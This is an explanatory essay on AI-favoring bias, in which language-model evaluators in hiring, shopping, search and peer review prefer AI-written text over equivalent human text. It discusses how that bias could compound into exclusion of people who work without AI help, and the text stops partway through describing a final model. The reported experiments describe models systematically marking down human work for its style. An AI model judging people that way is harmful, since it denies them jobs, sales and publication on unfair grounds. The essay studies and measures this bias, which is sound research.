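# How small AI-favoring biases could compound into large disadvantages for people without AI assistance

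## What is the argument, and what would have to be true?

AI-favoring bias is a tendency to pick an option that an AI model wrote or represents over an equivalent human one more often than the option's merits warrant. Most research on it concerns choices by large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Employers, shops and search companies now also use these models to sort through what people send them. Experiments have measured the bias mainly in one-off choices between two texts, but some of the researchers who measured it worry that the same modest preference, repeated across hiring, purchasing and search, could eventually exclude people who act without AI help.

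Suppose a potter sells her bowls through an online marketplace, is looking for a part-time office job, and keeps a blog about glazes. She writes everything herself. A shopper asks an AI assistant for a salad bowl, and the assistant compares her listing with one that a language model drafted for a rival. An employer's screening model compares her cover letter with forty that other applicants produced with ChatGPT. A search engine built on a language model chooses between her post on celadon and an AI-written one. Each of these AI evaluators slightly favors the AI-written text, for no good reason. She would hardly notice one such loss, but the argument is that several hundred could compound into a large disadvantage.

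It is hard to estimate how often people encounter AI evaluators. *The State of AI in HR 2026* (2026), from SHRM, the American association of human-resources professionals, reports that 46% of organizations expected to use AI in HR that year, but this includes much more than screening applicants. According to The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026), AI filters reject the vast majority of applications, and employers consider the volume too large for staff to handle in the traditional way. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to US retail sites grew 91% in a year, but that doesn't show how much shopping goes through AI.

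The potter is an unassisted person, someone who writes, applies, sells or negotiates without help from an AI model. Her rival, who had a model draft the listing, is assisted. Assistance can also come from an AI agent, a language model that acts on someone's behalf, for example by searching, applying, buying or negotiating. A seller with an agent may never read the listing it posts.

Measuring the bias takes two numbers. The choice share is the percentage of paired comparisons in which the chooser picks the AI-written option, so 50% means no preference. The human baseline is the choice share when people judge the same AI-written options. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) collected both in *AI–AI bias*, the source of most of this argument. For research abstracts written by GPT-4, the models' choice share was 78% and the human baseline was 61%. The models' share is 28 points above an even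 split, but Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, count only the 17 points above the human baseline as bias, because whatever people also like about the AI text may be real quality. The baseline is rough, since it comes from 13 research assistants. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison for short stories. Without labels showing who wrote each story, human judges found the human and AI stories largely indistinguishable in quality, while the model judge strongly favored the AI ones.

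### Two scenarios

Laurito and colleagues describe two scenarios in which such a bias could do large-scale damage. In the one they call conservative, AI models remain assistants. Companies and institutions use them to get through large volumes of pitches, and the assistants favor pitches written with the help of the best models. People then have to pay for that help so that AI evaluators don't mark them down. Laurito and colleagues call this cost a "gate tax."

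The gate tax hurts people who cannot or will not pay it, because they lose sales and interviews, but it also takes money from those who do pay. If the potter spends $20 a month on a model that rewrites listings that were already good, buyers learn nothing new about her bowls and the whole fee is wasted. If the model also saves her three hours a week, only part of the fee is gate tax. Access may also depend on social and cultural capital, which Laurito and colleagues mention. In practice, that would include knowing which tool to use and how to ask it for what one wants.

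In their other scenario, which they label speculative, AI agents, or firms tied closely to their own proprietary models, trade as independent actors. Everyone else may then lose access to the best text generation. If the agents favor AI-written offers, they gradually come to deal mostly with one another, and human workers lose ground as a class. Unlike with the gate tax, the potter can't pay to make her listings competitive, because nobody will sell her the text generation she needs. This scenario overlaps with the wider worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) that humans will slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state.

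Laurito and colleagues concede that even without bias, agents might segregate themselves in this way and AI could widen social divides. For example, an agent might prefer other agents because they answer in a second. So evidence that agents mostly trade with agents would not by itself show that bias was the reason.

### Five conditions

Neither scenario follows from a measured preference alone. To get from one biased choice to the exclusion of unassisted people, five things have to hold:

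1. AI evaluators show an AI-favoring bias in single choices.
2. The same people meet the bias repeatedly, and it does not cancel out from one evaluator to the next.
3. Early losses worsen later chances.
4. AI assistance is costly or unequally available.
5. Neither competition nor rules correct the bias.

These are matters of degree, and the conclusion weakens in a different way depending on which of them gives out.

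The argument requires a bias in individual choices, because otherwise there is nothing to compound. Without that bias, people with AI assistance might still do better because their letters are clearer or they send more of them, but that would be the much older complaint about unequal tools.

Repetition matters because a single biased evaluator does a person little harm. If one shopping assistant ranks the potter's listing low and another ranks it high, she loses some sales and gains others, and over a year the errors largely cancel out. But they cancel out only if the evaluators' tastes differ. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) re-analyzed the data of Laurito and colleagues and found that the five models in it shared a taste for AI-written text, with no detectable self-preference, meaning an extra preference for text from the evaluator's own model. If each model favored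 only its own prose, the potter would lose out only where her rival used the same model as the evaluator. With a shared taste, she is at a disadvantage with nearly every evaluator, whichever model her rival uses.

All five of those models date from 2024 or earlier, however. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on cover letters by eleven different models. The nine evaluators agreed fairly well on which letter was best for a given candidate when they saw only the letters (an average rank correlation of 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement), but much less when they also read the CV (0.27). Every letter came from an AI model, so the study offers only indirect evidence about people who write their own. Still, it suggests that evaluators' preferences overlap less when they have better information, which would leave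 more room for errors to cancel out. The bias would also have to appear in many kinds of decision. Futurism reported that Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote the original study, expects it in job applications, schoolwork and grants, but this was a prediction based on experiments with products, abstracts and film summaries.

Losses can also feed back into further losses. Laurito and colleagues borrow the idea of cumulative disadvantage from research on racial discrimination, where a loss in one institution leads to losses in others, and they name three channels for it. The first is that lost income limits access to capital, so if the potter sells less this year, she can't buy a new kiln next year. The second is that AI agents that favor dealing with other AI agents build networks of repeat partners, and sellers outside those networks become harder to find. The third, and worst, begins once bias has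 depressed the sales of unassisted sellers. An evaluator that treats "unassisted" as a sign of weak sales is then statistically correct, and it marks those sellers down further for a difference that earlier bias produced. Without this feedback, the potter's losses still add up, but the gap between her and her rival stays roughly constant instead of widening. She might still end up excluded from anything that requires passing many biased stages in a row.

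If good assistance were instead free and easy for everyone, hardly anyone would remain unassisted except by choice. People who refuse on principle would still lose out, and for the rest the gate tax would be time and bother, but it would be a stretch to call this the exclusion of a class. Free help may not be good enough, however. The evaluators in the study by Pagan and colleagues consistently marked down letters from two small models that anyone can run on a laptop at no cost. Paying for the latest model would not always help either, since GPT-4o-mini did better than its successor, GPT-5-mini, when evaluators saw only the letters.

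Access to AI may also matter more for some people than for others. Human prose sometimes carries markers of class, region or race, and AI prose mostly lacks them. Laurito and colleagues think part of the bias may be a reaction to those markers. If so, the bias would do the most harm to many of the people with the least access to good AI. Their data cannot separate this from a reaction to AI style itself.

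The last condition is that neither competition nor regulation corrects the bias. Gary Becker's economic model of discrimination holds that under perfect competition the effect of biased employers disappears over time, because unbiased rivals hire the good workers they pass over. Laurito and colleagues point out that later models with market friction or imperfect reasoning allow the bias to persist. Becker's mechanism depends on a rival who recognizes the potter's worth, but a rival who licenses the same screening model will make the same mistake. If competition or regulation does correct the bias, the harm is temporary, though it could still last for several years of someone's working life.

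The argument is demanding because it needs all five conditions to hold. Someone who gives each condition a four-in-five chance, and treats them as independent, should give all five together about a one-in-three chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). But the conditions are probably not independent. If most evaluators run on a handful of models, the bias repeats more reliably and there is less variety for competition to select from, so those two conditions would tend to hold or fail together.

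### Bias, quality and speed

Suppose the potter loses the office job to an applicant who used AI. The cause may be AI-favoring bias, if the screening model read two equally good letters and scored the other one higher for its style. Or the other letter may have been better, because it answered the advertisement point by point where hers rambled, and a human manager would have picked it too. Or the letters may have been equally good and the rival sent out more of them, which is an advantage even if no evaluator favors anyone. If one application in 20 leads to an interview, the rate The Irish Times reported, and each application succeeds or fails independently, a person who sends ten has about a 40% chance of at least one interview, while a person whose AI agent sends a hundred has a better than 99% chance.

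The potter gets the same rejection email in each case, but the remedies differ. Correcting the evaluator would remove a bias but not a real difference in quality, for which the obvious remedy is to give her writing help too. Neither would reduce the advantage of volume, which an employer might address by capping applications. There is also the least reason to think that volume benefits anyone else. Wiles and Horton, whose work Pagan and colleagues cite, found that giving generative AI to both sides of a labor market increased the number of applications without making matching more efficient.

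The experiments of Laurito and colleagues rule out volume as an explanation, because each trial compares one human text with one AI text about the same item. Quality is harder to rule out. In *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, a letter criticizing the study, Yu (2025) suggests that amateur human writing may look less polished than AI prose even when the substance is equally good, and that models trained to imitate effective communication may just be rewarding effective communication. Yu leaves open whether the answer is to correct the bias or to widen access to AI. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the product listings and abstracts were mostly expert work. They add that if "effective" no longer means effective with human readers, the finding is that AI models are better than people at persuading AI models, which is the risk they set out to study.

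That reply is a good answer to the claim that models and people simply have the same preferences, but it does not rule out that a model picks up on real signs of quality that people miss. In *AI AI Bias*, the first version of the study, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) allowed that models might be superhuman shoppers, though they thought a bias peculiar to the models was much more likely. They were also more cautious in that version about research papers, calling the diagnosis inconclusive because human judges leaned toward GPT-4's abstracts too, and because the style of an abstract is a fair sample of the style of the full paper. A product listing tells a buyer much less about how well the product is made, and for products the human judges preferred the human text while most of the models preferred the AI text.

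## How strongly do AI models favor AI-written options in a single choice?

Laurito and colleagues found a bias that ranged from 53 percentage points for product listings to zero for film summaries, depending on the kind of item and which model wrote the text. They collected 109 product listings from an e-commerce site, 100 scientific abstracts and 250 film plot summaries, all written by humans. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three models that anyone can download (Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) then wrote competing versions. The same five models did the choosing, so each judged its own texts and those of the other four.

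The prompts resembled ordinary requests to an assistant, such as to recommend one of two products or one of two papers for a literature review. The models weren't told who had written each text, and they saw every pair twice, in opposite orders.

Laurito and colleagues tried to keep the content of the two texts the same. For products, GPT-4 first reduced the human listing to a list of features, and the writing model worked from that list and the product's title. For papers, the writing model read the full text without the abstract. It also had to roughly match the length of the human abstract, because otherwise it wrote two or three times as much. The film summaries are the weakest match, because the writing model got only a title and a year and had to supply the plot from memory. Some of the difference in choices there could come from which events each summary mentions.

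| Text written by | Item | Models choosing the AI text | People choosing the AI text | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Products | 89% | 36% | 53 |
| GPT-4 | Paper abstracts | 78% | 61% | 17 |
| GPT-4 | Films | 70% | 58% | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 | Products | 66% | 29% | 37 |
| GPT-3.5 | Paper abstracts | 60% | 49% | 11 |
| GPT-3.5 | Films | 56% | 57% | −1 |

GPT-4's texts did better than GPT-3.5's with both people and models in all three domains, so the models are partly responding to something that people also like.

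### How solid is the human baseline?

The gaps measure bias only as well as the human column reflects the real quality of the AI texts. Only six of the 13 research assistants judged each dataset, and all 13 were recruited from an online job board. They read only texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so there is no human baseline for the other three writers. If individual judges' choice shares varied with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of six judges would have a 95% margin of error of about 16 points. The film gap would be within that margin, the 17-point gap for GPT-4's abstracts would be just above it, and the product gap would be well above it.

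A much larger human sample suggests that people are close to indifferent when they don't know who wrote a text. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024) reports 16,200 judgments from online workers, a third of them made without labels showing who wrote each text. In those blind comparisons, people chose the AI version 51% of the time for rephrased encyclopedia paragraphs, 55% for news summaries and 51% for persuasive writing. These texts weren't product listings, but the results make the 36% that Laurito and colleagues found for products look low. If the true human figure for products were 55%, the gap between model and human preference for GPT-4's listings would still be 34 points.

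### Position bias

Many models tend to pick whichever option comes first. Laurito and colleagues show how this can hide a preference, using a hypothetical model that picks the first item 80% of the time regardless of content and picks the AI text nine times out of ten in the remaining 20% of cases. The AI text comes first in half of the trials, so the position bias adds 40 percentage points to the share of choices that go to the AI text (half of 80), and the other cases add 18 (90% of 20). The total is 58%, which looks like a mild preference, although the model picks the AI text 90% of the time when it chooses by content. Swapping the order keeps position from favoring either text, but the position bias still pulls the share toward 50%.

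The order of the options had a large effect in the real data. GPT-4 chose the first film summary 73% of the time. Żatuchin rebuilt the results from the original team's published counts and looked at the 27 runs that recorded position. In the median run, order alone decided the outcome for 40% of the items. Leaving those items out changed the AI text's choice share by an average of 14.5 percentage points.

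The gap disappears for GPT-3.5's film summaries, but that result is hard to interpret. When GPT-3.5 was choosing, it gave no valid answer in more than a fifth of the film trials, and in one run it picked the second summary nine times out of ten. The 56% may therefore reflect unreliable answers more than agreement with human taste.

For someone like the potter, though, the number diluted by position bias is more relevant. When a shopping assistant picks the first listing regardless of content, and the order is random, she wins half the time. Position bias hides how strongly the assistant favors her rival's prose, but it also reduces how many sales she loses to that preference.

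### Shared taste or self-preference?

Because the same five models wrote and chose, Żatuchin could test whether each one favored its own text. For each kind of item, the results fill a grid with a row for every writer and a column for every chooser. The analysis splits the choice share in each cell into parts:

choice share = overall average + writer effect + chooser effect + own-model premium (only where writer and chooser are the same) + error

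The writer effect is how attractive a model's text is to all choosers, and the chooser effect is how much a model leans toward AI text in general. Self-preference is what remains, after these two effects, on the diagonal of the grid, where models judge their own text. In a complete grid, it equals the average of the diagonal cells minus the average of all the others.

For products, the models chose their own text 78.8% of the time and other models' text 77.5% of the time, a premium of 1.3 percentage points. The premium was −1.0 points for abstracts and 5.4 for films. Across all 21,828 valid trials, it was 1.9 points (p = 0.14). Żatuchin calculated the p-value by reshuffling which chooser counted as "self" for each writer. Of the 120 possible arrangements, 17 produced a premium at least as large as the observed one.

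A regression on the individual choices would have made the pooled premium look highly significant. Żatuchin rejects that reading because results vary between cells about four times as much as chance in the individual trials would produce. The test on whole cells had a 97% chance of detecting a true premium of five points, but it cannot rule out a premium of two or three. Even that would be tiny next to the models' shared taste for GPT-4's product listings, which all five chose between 77% and 95% of the time, compared with 36% for people.

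Żatuchin declares a commercial interest in the question because he runs Rankfor.AI, which sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands. If AI systems have the same preferences, a brand can appeal to all of them with one text. But the counts are public, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

Earlier studies reported self-preference, but much of it disappears under better controls. A common method is to count how often a model votes for its own answer when that answer is wrong. But a model that could not solve a problem may also be bad at grading it, and may pick its own answer by accident. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the judge's answer with a different model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge votes for that answer just as often, authorship does not explain its original vote. Across 37,448 evaluation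 pairs, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control.

The remaining effect was substantial for some models. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama 3.3 70B favored its own wrong answers by 23 points more than it favored other models' wrong answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) attributes another part of the effect to answer quality, since stronger models favor themselves more, but largely because their answers are better.

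Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed writing style from the test by having ten recent models each pick 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200. All ten models then rated the resulting sets. Once the researchers controlled for the quality of the sets and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score, the models' average preference for their own sets was practically zero. But a set labeled "your own selection" scored about 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale than one labeled as another language model's, regardless of which model had made it.

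The newest study, *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026), had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon score 90 texts that the three had written. It used a row-and-column method much like Żatuchin's. With neutral filenames, GPT gave its own family's texts 0.34 points more than expected on a ten-point scale, Gemini gave its own 0.55 more, and Claude gave its own 0.28 less. So the lack of detectable self-preference in models from 2023 and 2024 may not hold for current ones.

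### Do newer models still favor AI text?

AI wrote all 90 of Popov's texts, so they cannot show whether current models favor AI writing over human writing. Other studies have tested this on newer models than Laurito and colleagues used, with conflicting results.

In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had nine small models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen3, choose between human and AI summaries of news stories and how-to articles. They matched the summaries for length at about 100 words and counted a preference only when a model chose the same summary in both orders. The models rarely chose the human summary, even when the AI summary came from a model with just one billion parameters. For all but the smallest of the nine models, the preference for AI text was stronger when the two summaries shared fewer words and phrases.

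The study had no human judges, so better AI summaries could explain some of this. A blind test by Zhu and colleagues provides a rough human comparison: people chose AI summaries of articles from some of the same news outlets 55% of the time. That preference is mild, so quality is unlikely to explain everything, but the summaries in that test were less than half as long as those in this study.

The bias also appeared in a simulation of academic publishing. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-REVal*, had an AI system write 100 machine-learning papers on the same topics as 100 human submissions to a leading conference. The system predicted its experimental results instead of running experiments, but reviewers built on DeepSeek-R1 still preferred the AI paper in 66% of the pairs and the human paper in 26%. They would have accepted 78% of the AI papers and 49% of the human ones. Reviewers built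 on three other models showed the same pattern.

Human annotators then compared the 15 pairs with the widest score differences. Unlike the AI reviewers, they preferred the human paper more often, choosing it in 57% of cases and the AI paper in 33%. These pairs were selected for their extreme differences, so they are not a fair baseline for all 100, but they show that people often did not share the AI reviewers' strongest preferences. Tone may be part of the reason. The AI reviewers gave low scores to human papers that focused on risks, bias or limitations, whereas the AI papers kept a positive tone even on these subjects.

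Real peer review shows much less favoritism. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) analyzed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three machine-learning conferences, using a statistical detector to find AI-assisted text. At one of the conferences, AI-assisted reviews scored human papers 0.25 points higher than unassisted reviews did on a ten-point scale, and scored AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The apparent favoritism of 0.38 points shrank to about 0.1 points (p = 0.058) when they compared different reviews of the same paper, because AI-assisted reviews are lenient toward weak papers in general and AI-assisted papers are more often weak.

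This result may differ from the simulation's partly because a person decides the final score in real peer review and can overrule the AI. However, Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o review papers alone, and among accepted papers it showed no extra leniency toward the AI-assisted ones. Another difference is how much of each paper AI wrote. The detector classed a paper as AI-assisted once an estimated 15% of its text came from a model, while in the simulation AI wrote everything.

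### What happens when the text carries a label?

The models in the original experiments could infer authorship only from style, if they inferred it at all. Yu therefore doubts that the bias concerns identity and suggests that models may be responding to surface regularities in the writing. In their reply, Kulveit and colleagues accept this as another way to describe the result, as a halo effect in which AI style makes whatever it presents look better. They add that the model would still be treating prose style as evidence about the product, and that people would be harmed in the same way.

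If models favored AI authors as such, they should choose AI-written texts more often when labels identify the authors, but they choose them less often. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one trivial anecdote in 99 styles. Each passage was paired with a GPT-4 version, and 13 models and 556 people chose the one that better matched the intended style.

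| Labels shown | Models choosing the AI text | People choosing the AI text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 55.3% |
| Correct | 29.8% | 47.8% |
| Swapped, so that the AI text appears human | 64.1% | 61.5% |

Without labels, the models were slightly less likely than people to choose the AI text, so they showed no AI-favoring bias in this domain. However, Queneau is a celebrated author whose book may have been in the models' training data, and most sellers' prose would be easier for AI text to beat. Labels made the models much less favorable to AI text. The difference between the two labeled conditions was 34 points for models and 14 for people. Models may have learned the human prejudice against machine writing from their training data, as Haverals and Martin suggest, and applied it more strongly than people do.

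Popov found a much weaker version of the same effect in the newest models by changing only the filename. The AI-written texts scored 0.11 to 0.13 points higher out of ten when the filename named a person (Sergey, Chen or Catherine) than when it named an AI (ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini). The pattern was less consistent on four texts Popov wrote himself, which Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored slightly higher when the filename named an AI.

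So reliable labels might weaken or even reverse the advantage of AI-written offers. But sellers would have a strong reason to lie, because AI text that passed as human did best. Popov notes that EU law has required AI output to carry a machine-readable mark since 2026. The mark would help the potter only if it survived her rival's editing and the shopping assistant took it into account.

### Is the bias small?

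Models strongly favor AI-written product listings. When GPT-4 wrote the rival listing, people chose the human-written one 64% of the time, while models chose it 11% of the time. A seller who writes her own listings would keep about a sixth of the wins she would have had with human buyers. Even if people really chose the AI listing 55% of the time, she would keep only about a quarter. If GPT-3.5 wrote the rival listing, she would keep about half.

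The losses are smaller for abstracts and film summaries. Against GPT-4's versions, human-written abstracts get 39% of the wins when people judge and 22% when models do. For human-written film summaries, the share falls from 42% to 30%, but there were so few judges that this result is compatible with no bias at all.

All of these comparisons used two descriptions of the same item, so the chooser had almost nothing but the prose to go on. An assistant comparing two different salad bowls also sees their prices and sizes, and a preference strong enough to settle a tie may not outweigh a difference of five dollars. Li and colleagues give some idea of how much style matters when there is more to judge. They had a model rephrase human papers while preserving the content, and after it had polished 40% of the text, the average review score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 out of ten. The threshold for acceptance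 was 6, so an increase of that size could easily determine whether a borderline paper is accepted, though it would seldom rescue a bad one.

The 0.1-point effect that Sharma and colleagues found in real peer review is small by that standard and may be zero. The product result most needs repeating with current models and more human judges, because it is by far the largest and involves a choice people already made before they began asking AI to make it for them.

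## How can a small bias at each stage become a large gap at the end?

An employer might evaluate applicants for an office job in five stages: a résumé screen, a ranking of cover letters, a written exercise, an interview and a final comparison of the shortlist. Suppose that at every stage 38% of unassisted applicants pass, compared with 40% of equally qualified applicants with AI help. Dividing the unassisted rate by the assisted rate gives a pass-rate ratio of 0.95. An employer looking at any one stage would probably attribute the difference to chance.

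Over the whole process the difference is harder to overlook. If an assisted applicant passes the stages with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₖ, and the stages are independent of one another, the chance of passing all of them is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ. For an unassisted applicant, each probability in that product is smaller by a factor of r, the pass-rate ratio, so:

final ratio = rᵏ

With r = 0.95, the final ratio is 0.77 after five stages and 0.60 after ten. It drops below one half at the fourteenth. At a ratio of 0.60, unassisted people need about 167 applications to get as many jobs as assisted people get from 100.

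### One long process or many separate chances

The formula only works for stages in sequence, where a person must pass one to reach the next. Most of what the potter does online doesn't work that way. If shopping assistants buy 95 of her bowls for every 100 they buy from an equally good assisted seller, she is 5% behind after a week and after ten years. Having many separate chances can even make the bias matter less. Someone who gets an interview from 5% of applications has a 92% chance of at least one interview after 50 applications. A pass-rate ratio of 0.95 lowers the interview rate to 4.75% and the chance of at least one interview to 91%.

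Whether a small bias compounds depends less on how many biased decisions a person faces than on how strongly each result affects the next. Suppose the potter pays for clay and kiln time only from last year's sales. In the first year she sells 5% less than the assisted seller, so in the second year she has 5% less to sell, and she again loses 5% of those sales to the bias. By the tenth year her sales are 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of her rival's, although no evaluator has become more biased. Laurito and colleagues describe this as cumulative disadvantage. A bank loan in the second year would interrupt it by covering the clay and kiln time that her reduced sales could not.

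### Why scarcity makes it worse

The ratio of 0.95 would not survive if the employer became pickier, because the same bias does more damage when fewer people pass. Suppose a screening model scores every applicant. The assisted applicants' scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, and equally good unassisted applicants score 0.2 lower because of their style. Everyone above a cut-off t passes, so the pass-rate ratio is:

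r = [1 − Φ(t + 0.2)] / [1 − Φ(t)]

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. The last column repeats the calculation for a shift of 0.3.

| Assisted applicants who pass | Unassisted applicants who pass (shift of 0.2) | Ratio (shift of 0.2) | Ratio (shift of 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42% | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 6.9% | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| 1% | 0.58% | 0.58 | 0.43 |

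The bias only changes the result for applicants who would otherwise have passed by less than 0.2. They make up 16% of those who would otherwise pass when the cut-off admits half of all applicants. When it admits only 1%, they make up 42%, because successful applicants' scores are then clustered closer to the cut-off.

An evaluator with this bias would look almost neutral in a paired test. Given one assisted and one unassisted applicant, picked at random from equally qualified groups, it would prefer the assisted one 56% of the time. In most of Laurito and colleagues' tests, GPT-4's texts were chosen well over 56% of the time. Those figures do not convert directly into a shift in applicants' scores, because real applicants also differ in experience and skill, which dilutes the effect of style.

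Scarcity and repetition can also combine. An employer who cuts the pool to the top 1% in one step produces a ratio of 0.58. If the employer instead uses two independent steps, each passing the top 10% of assisted applicants, the ratio falls to 0.69² = 0.48 because the bias applies at both steps.

### When later stages add nothing

Real stages are rarely independent. At the extreme, an employer's software might compute one score and check it against the same cut-off at every stage. Everyone who passes the first check then passes all the others, and a ratio of 0.84 stays at 0.84 no matter how many checks follow. If later stages use the same score but raise the cut-off, the highest cut-off alone determines who passes every stage.

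Most hiring falls somewhere in between. Take two stages that would each pass half of the assisted applicants, with a bias of 0.2 at both. If the scores are independent, the final ratio is 0.71. If they have a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.77, and if they are identical, it is 0.84. (Correlation is less welcome when many employers use one screening model, since a second application is then hardly a fresh chance.)

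A fair later stage can shrink the gap left by a biased one. Unassisted people who pass a biased screen are better on average than the assisted people who pass it, because they had to meet a higher standard. Suppose the screen measures merit perfectly apart from the bias, and it passes the top half of assisted applicants. The unassisted people it wrongly rejects are all slightly above average. If a fair and equally accurate interviewer then hires only people in the top 10%, none of those wrongly rejected would have got the job anyway, and the final ratio returns to 1.

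Interviews are not that accurate. If the scores at the two stages have a correlation of 0.5, and the fair interview also has a pass mark at the average, 69% of the unassisted candidates who reach the interview pass it, compared with 67% of the assisted ones. The final ratio rises only from 0.84 to 0.88.

The order of the stages also matters. A lenient biased screen followed by a strict fair interview does little lasting harm if both measure merit well. When a lenient fair screen comes first and a strict biased stage makes the final decision, the ratio is 0.69, and there is no later stage to correct the bias.

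### Simulated careers

Most research on how small biases accumulate concerns women's careers. In *Male-female differences*, a widely cited paper, Martell, Lane and Emrich (1996) simulated a company with eight levels and a fixed number of jobs at each. Employees left at random, and the remaining employees with the best evaluations moved up to replace them. Women's evaluations were slightly lower on average, and that alone made women scarcer toward the top.

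Studies in this tradition often report bias as the share of the variation in evaluations that gender explains, which makes the bias seem smaller than it is. For two groups of equal size whose averages are d standard deviations apart, that share is d²/(d² + 4). A shift of 0.2 standard deviations explains only 1% of the variation, yet it keeps out 42% of the people who should have made a top-1% cut.

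*Bias in context* (Hardy, Tey and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis, found a shift of 0.30 against women in hiring evaluations, compared with 1.61 in favor of better-qualified applicants. By the formula, gender explains about 2% of the variation and qualifications 39%. In a paired choice, a well-qualified man would beat a poorly qualified man about 87% of the time, and a well-qualified woman would beat the same man 82% of the time. But she would beat an equally qualified man only 42% of the time. So the bias matters most between applicants who are nearly equal, as those on a shortlist usually are. Hardy and colleagues also simulated hiring across a wide range of scenarios and concluded that small biases in evaluation have big consequences. In the table above, with a shift of 0.3, women would get through a top-10% cut at 57% of the rate for men.

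Du, Nordell and Joseph (2021), in *Insidious Nonetheless*, replaced Martell's general bias with six specific ones that earlier research had documented. Employees in their eight-level company work on projects that have an even chance of success or failure, and each success raises an employee's standing while each failure lowers it. At each round of promotions, a random 15% of people at every level leave, and the employees with the highest standing move up. Women gain a little less from successes and lose a little more from failures, whether they work alone or in mixed teams. They also lose standing if they complain, and they get fewer "stretch" projects, which count three times as much as ordinary ones. The bias in credit for projects averages 3%, or 2.2% of the variation.

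Half of the new hires were women, but with all six biases in effect, men ended up with 84% of the top-level jobs, leaving about 19 women for every 100 men. Reaching the top level takes seven promotions, so women's chance of each promotion must have averaged about 0.79 times men's (0.79⁷ ≈ 0.19). A 3% difference in credit had become a 21% difference in the chance of promotion.

Much of that growth happens between promotions. In a simplified version of the model, suppose half of all projects succeed. A man gains one point for a success and loses one for a failure, while a woman gains 0.97 and loses 1.03. After 100 projects, the average man is at zero and the average woman is at −3. Luck spreads people's scores out with a standard deviation of about 10 points, so she is 0.3 standard deviations behind. After 400 projects she is 12 points behind, but the standard deviation has only doubled to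 20, so the gap is 0.6 standard deviations. The effect of bias grows in proportion to the number of projects, while the spread from luck grows only with the square root of that number, so a bias too small to detect in one project eventually shows up in the totals.

This fits what Du and colleagues found when they switched on the biases one at a time. The largest disparities came from small biases that applied frequently. Unequal access to stretch projects could transform a career, but such projects were too rare to change the make-up of every level. Women at the top also had better records than the men at their level, as one would expect of people who had passed through biased stages. Those records helped them little in this company, because it had no fair stage at which a better record could offset the earlier bias.

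The gap also tends to grow with the number of promotion rounds. *Simulating Gender Stratification* (Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich, 2007) compared companies with seven, six and five levels. Women tended to hold more of the senior jobs in the smaller companies, because there were fewer competitions between the bottom and the top and fewer candidates in each. The decline in women's share of jobs also leveled off just below the chief executive, where a special rule replaced all the vice-presidents at once. Filling so many jobs together used up more of the candidates, so there was less selection. Bias in evaluations was the strongest single cause tested, but it did not account for the whole gap on its own. Even with a 5% bias, the stronger of the two tested, women held more of the upper-level jobs than the 17% the simulation was meant to reproduce.

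### How long does it take?

Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024) challenge these results most directly in *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process*. They rebuilt Martell's simulation and found that men's advantage took decades of typical promotion cycles to develop. It also developed only if the average difference in ratings stayed constant, both groups' ratings were equally spread out, and people left at random at a low, constant rate.

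The attrition rate matters because people who leave stop accumulating losses. If 15% of employees leave in each cycle, the average stay is between six and seven cycles. At 30% it is just over three, so a newcomer with no accumulated losses soon replaces someone who has fallen behind. Meldgin and colleagues found that the cumulative effect was larger when attrition was lower and when it depended less on performance. They suggest that developing talent and recognizing high performers might do more for women at the top than programs to reduce bias in evaluations.

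Their results don't contradict the arithmetic, but they cast doubt on how fast the gap grows. It seems to grow faster in Du and colleagues' simulated company. They measured employees' records after 20 promotion cycles, and a popular account of the simulation, Emory University's *This Is How Everyday Sexism Could Stop You From Getting That Promotion* (2021), covers only ten simulated years. This is probably because women in that company face several kinds of bias, on many projects, before each promotion, while Martell's simulation includes only the evaluations. How long a small bias takes to produce a large gap therefore depends heavily on how many biased judgments the modeler assumes per year, and Du and colleagues had little direct evidence for that number.

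### How little bias an evaluator needs

So far the bias has been a fixed deduction from someone's score. *On the magnification of small biases in decision-making* (Davies, Van Wesep and Waters, 2019) shows that an evaluator with almost no bias can still produce a large gap if the evaluator also decides whom to investigate. In the paper's model, a manager chooses one of two candidates, A and B. Each is good with probability Q. Hiring a good candidate is worth V, and hiring a bad one is worth nothing. The manager can put effort e into checking a candidate, which reduces the manager's payoff by e²/2. The check gives the right answer with probability (1 + e)/2, so with no effort it is no better than a coin toss.

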